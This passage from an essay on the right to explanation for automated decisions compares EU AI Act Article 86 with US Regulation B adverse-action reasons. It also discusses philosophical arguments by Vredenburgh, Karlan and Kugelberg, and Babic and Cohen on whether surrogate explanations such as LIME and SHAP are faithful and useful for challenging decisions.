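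Article 86 can apply to decisions that are only partly automated, so it could help an applicant whose loan officer really weighed the score against other evidence. Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply in that case. Article 86 covers only what other EU law does not already provide, and only the systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. Annex III does not list programs that read X-rays for fractures, so the boy's parents could not use Article 86 to ask the hospital about his wrist.

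It is unclear when this right begins. Cuatrecasas, a law firm, explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the amendment postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading the delay does not affect it. But the right depends on the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and those rules are in one of the postponed sections, so the right may not apply to any system before December 2027. The same goes for deployers' duty to tell people that they are using high-risk AI to make decisions about them. Until that duty begins, many people won't know that AI was used in a decision about them, so they won't know to ask for an explanation.

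### Specific reasons in American credit law

American lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that rejects an application must normally notify the applicant within 30 days and either state the specific principal reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. The duty is the same whether a person or a program made the decision, so American applicants never needed a ruling like the one on SCHUFA.

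The reasons can be very brief, however. The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to write "length of residence" without saying how or why this counted against the applicant. The reasons must be factors the scoring system actually used, even if nobody outside the bank can see how they relate to repaying a loan. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

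A lender still has to choose which factors were the principal ones. The commentary accepts several methods, including comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed or for all applicants. In an invented example, these two comparisons lead to letters that list different reasons.

| | Income | Debts | Recent applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points of the refused applicant | 20 | 10 | 5 |
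| Average among people who only just passed | 25 | 22 | 20 |
| Average among all applicants | 38 | 18 | 20 |

Compared with people who only just passed, the applicant is 5 points short on income, 12 on debts and 15 on recent applications, so the letter would list his recent applications first. Compared with all applicants, he is 18 points short on income, 8 on debts and 15 on recent applications, so the letter would list his income first. The first letter might persuade him to wait six months, and the second to look for a better-paid job. Both letters would be true, and Regulation B allows either. SHAP explanations also depend on which group is used for comparison.

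The American rule guarantees nearly everyone a quick answer, but the answer may be three words long. The European standard requires a fuller explanation, but CK was still waiting for hers more than five years after a court had found that she was entitled to one.

### An argument for a right to explanation

These laws assume that institutions owe people explanations. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends that assumption in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). One of her examples is a scoring model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify bad teachers. The model was complex and its makers kept it secret, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

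1. People have a right to something from decision-makers if it protects an important and widely shared interest from a real threat, if nothing else would protect that interest as well, and if the cost is one that everybody could reasonably accept.
2. People have an important interest in what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. This means having a say in the rules, planning their lives around them, and getting mistakes corrected.
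3. Powerful institutions that people can't avoid, such as courts, employers and lenders, threaten this interest when nobody can see how they decide.
4. Nothing protects the interest as well as explanations do.
5. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.
6. Therefore, people have a right to explanations from these institutions.

Few people would deny the second and third premises. Vredenburgh supports the fourth with the story of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs and was rejected for all of them. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most people with the same evidence would not have known they had grounds to complain. They would have needed to know what the test was supposed to predict and why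 the employers thought it relevant.

This is a good argument for telling people the reasons behind a rule, which neither SHAP nor a counterfactual supplies. It is less clear that Behm needed an explanation. His father filed the complaint with only the test result, so the story also suggests that people need lawyers. Vredenburgh partly accepts this, because she thinks institutions should also provide free experts and advocates. She compares them to the caseworkers who, before Indiana automated its welfare system, told people which form they had forgotten to sign.

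The fifth premise faces a dilemma. An explanation short enough to understand may be too crude to help, but a detailed one for each person would cost a great deal. Vredenburgh answers that a general description of the rules is often enough. Her example is an Australian program that looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It assumed that people earned their annual income evenly through the year. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including the fortnights when she rightly claimed benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could see, without an individual explanation, why their debt notices were wrong.

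That method could be stated in a sentence, but for neural networks Vredenburgh relies on techniques for building a simpler model, with explicit rules, that imitates the complex one. She describes such explanations as possible and cheap. If the imitation is misleading, much of her case for the fifth premise fails for these systems. She allows that the right sometimes rules out an opaque system altogether, when people have no chance to learn how to comply and the system either imposes serious harms or withholds something they are entitled to.

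Other philosophers reject a general right. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that it is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. Their doubts seem most plausible for open-ended decisions, such as choosing someone to lead a new research group. The people deciding may discover what they want only as they compare candidates, and they might choose worse if they had to state criteria that every candidate could check.

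### The explanation as bait and switch

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, dispute the assumption that imitations of a model can explain it. They imagine a law school that uses applicants' test scores and college grades to predict who will do well. On 150 invented students, a simple weighted sum makes 9 mistakes and a small neural network makes 6. The school uses the network, whose boundary between acceptance and rejection is a curve. To explain its decisions, the school draws a straight line that closely follows the curve around the average applicant.

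A student with a very high test score of 175 reads from the line that she needs a grade average of about 3.0, but the network requires 3.4. If she spends a year raising her average to 3.2, the school will turn her down again.

LIME's defenders can reply that it would draw a separate line for her. Babic and Cohen answer that this makes matters worse, because two applicants who compare their letters may find that the school gave them contradictory rules. They call such explanations insincere by design. That seems too harsh, since a curve's slope varies and each line can be accurate near its own applicant. A letter could honestly say that its rule holds only for small changes, but applicants who retake a test are hoping for a large one.

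Babic and Cohen also compare these methods to a court clerk whom a prisoner asks why the judge denied him parole. The clerk looks through that morning's cases, sees that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school certificate in prison, and gives this as the reason. If they had all worn blue T-shirts, that would have fitted the cases equally well. The comparison fits the version of SHAP that gave 5 points to a postcode the model never used. It doesn't fit LIME, which can change one feature of a case and run the model again. A clerk who could send the same prisoner back to the judge in a different shirt would find that the shirt made no difference.

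The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has argued that an institution needs to justify its decisions, not report what caused them. On her view, a bank may give any legitimate reason that fits the facts, such as a low income, even if its model relied on something else. Babic and Cohen reply with the example of two navy pilots flying one behind the other. If the leader slows down because of cloud but says it was because of the distance between them, the second pilot will not slow down the next time they meet cloud, and they may crash, even though distance would have been a good reason to slow down. People who have to plan around a decision-maker need to know its actual reasons.

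This is convincing for planning, and it is a strong objection to the American letters if lenders choose their "principal reasons" with an unfaithful method. It is a much weaker objection to counterfactuals, because the bank gets those by running the real model on changed details. Babic and Cohen accept that letting people try different inputs has some benefit, but warn that a boundary can move when the school retrains its network on new applicants. A counterfactual that was correct for last year's refusal can therefore be wrong for next year's application.

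Babic and Cohen want lawmakers to make readable models the default and ask anyone who wants an opaque one to show that it is more suitable. They would not ban opaque models everywhere, since some tasks, such as recognising images, may need them. For criminal justice and for allocating donated organs, they would accept a readable model even if it were less accurate. Vredenburgh takes a similar position on high-stakes decisions. The three disagree mainly about whether a simplified imitation of an opaque model is good enough for other decisions.

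### Finding out whether a decision was wrong

The European consumer organisation BEUC insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not do that. A loan applicant who is told he would have been approved if he had been in his job longer learns how the model treats job tenure, but not whether people who have just changed jobs default more often, or whether he would have defaulted.

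He can challenge the decision if the explanation conflicts with something he knows and the bank doesn't. The Australians knew when they had been out of work, and CK could see that the agency's two assessments of her didn't match. But if the data are right and the rule looks reasonable, he will find nothing in the letter to object to, even if the rule is bad. The pneumonia model's asthma rule, for example, was bad even though it accurately reflected the records the model was trained on.

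Some wrongs can be discovered only by comparing many cases, because no single explanation reveals them. Babic and Cohen imagine a judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences and says each time that the defendant showed no remorse. That reason may be acceptable in each case, but the judge never applies it to white defendants. Vredenburgh notes that American employment law already relies on comparisons across cases. Regulators look for statistical signs of discrimination, such as one group being hired at less than four-fifths the rate of the group with the highest rate. If they find such signs, the employer has to justify its methods.

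The expert in CK's case wanted a similar comparison when he asked for a year of other people's scores. Those scores could have shown whether the agency treated her as it treated everyone else, but not whether they predicted who would pay. A phone company, like a bank, never finds out whether the people it turned away would have paid. To test those refusals, it would have to give contracts to some people the agency rates as bad risks and see how many pay the €10.
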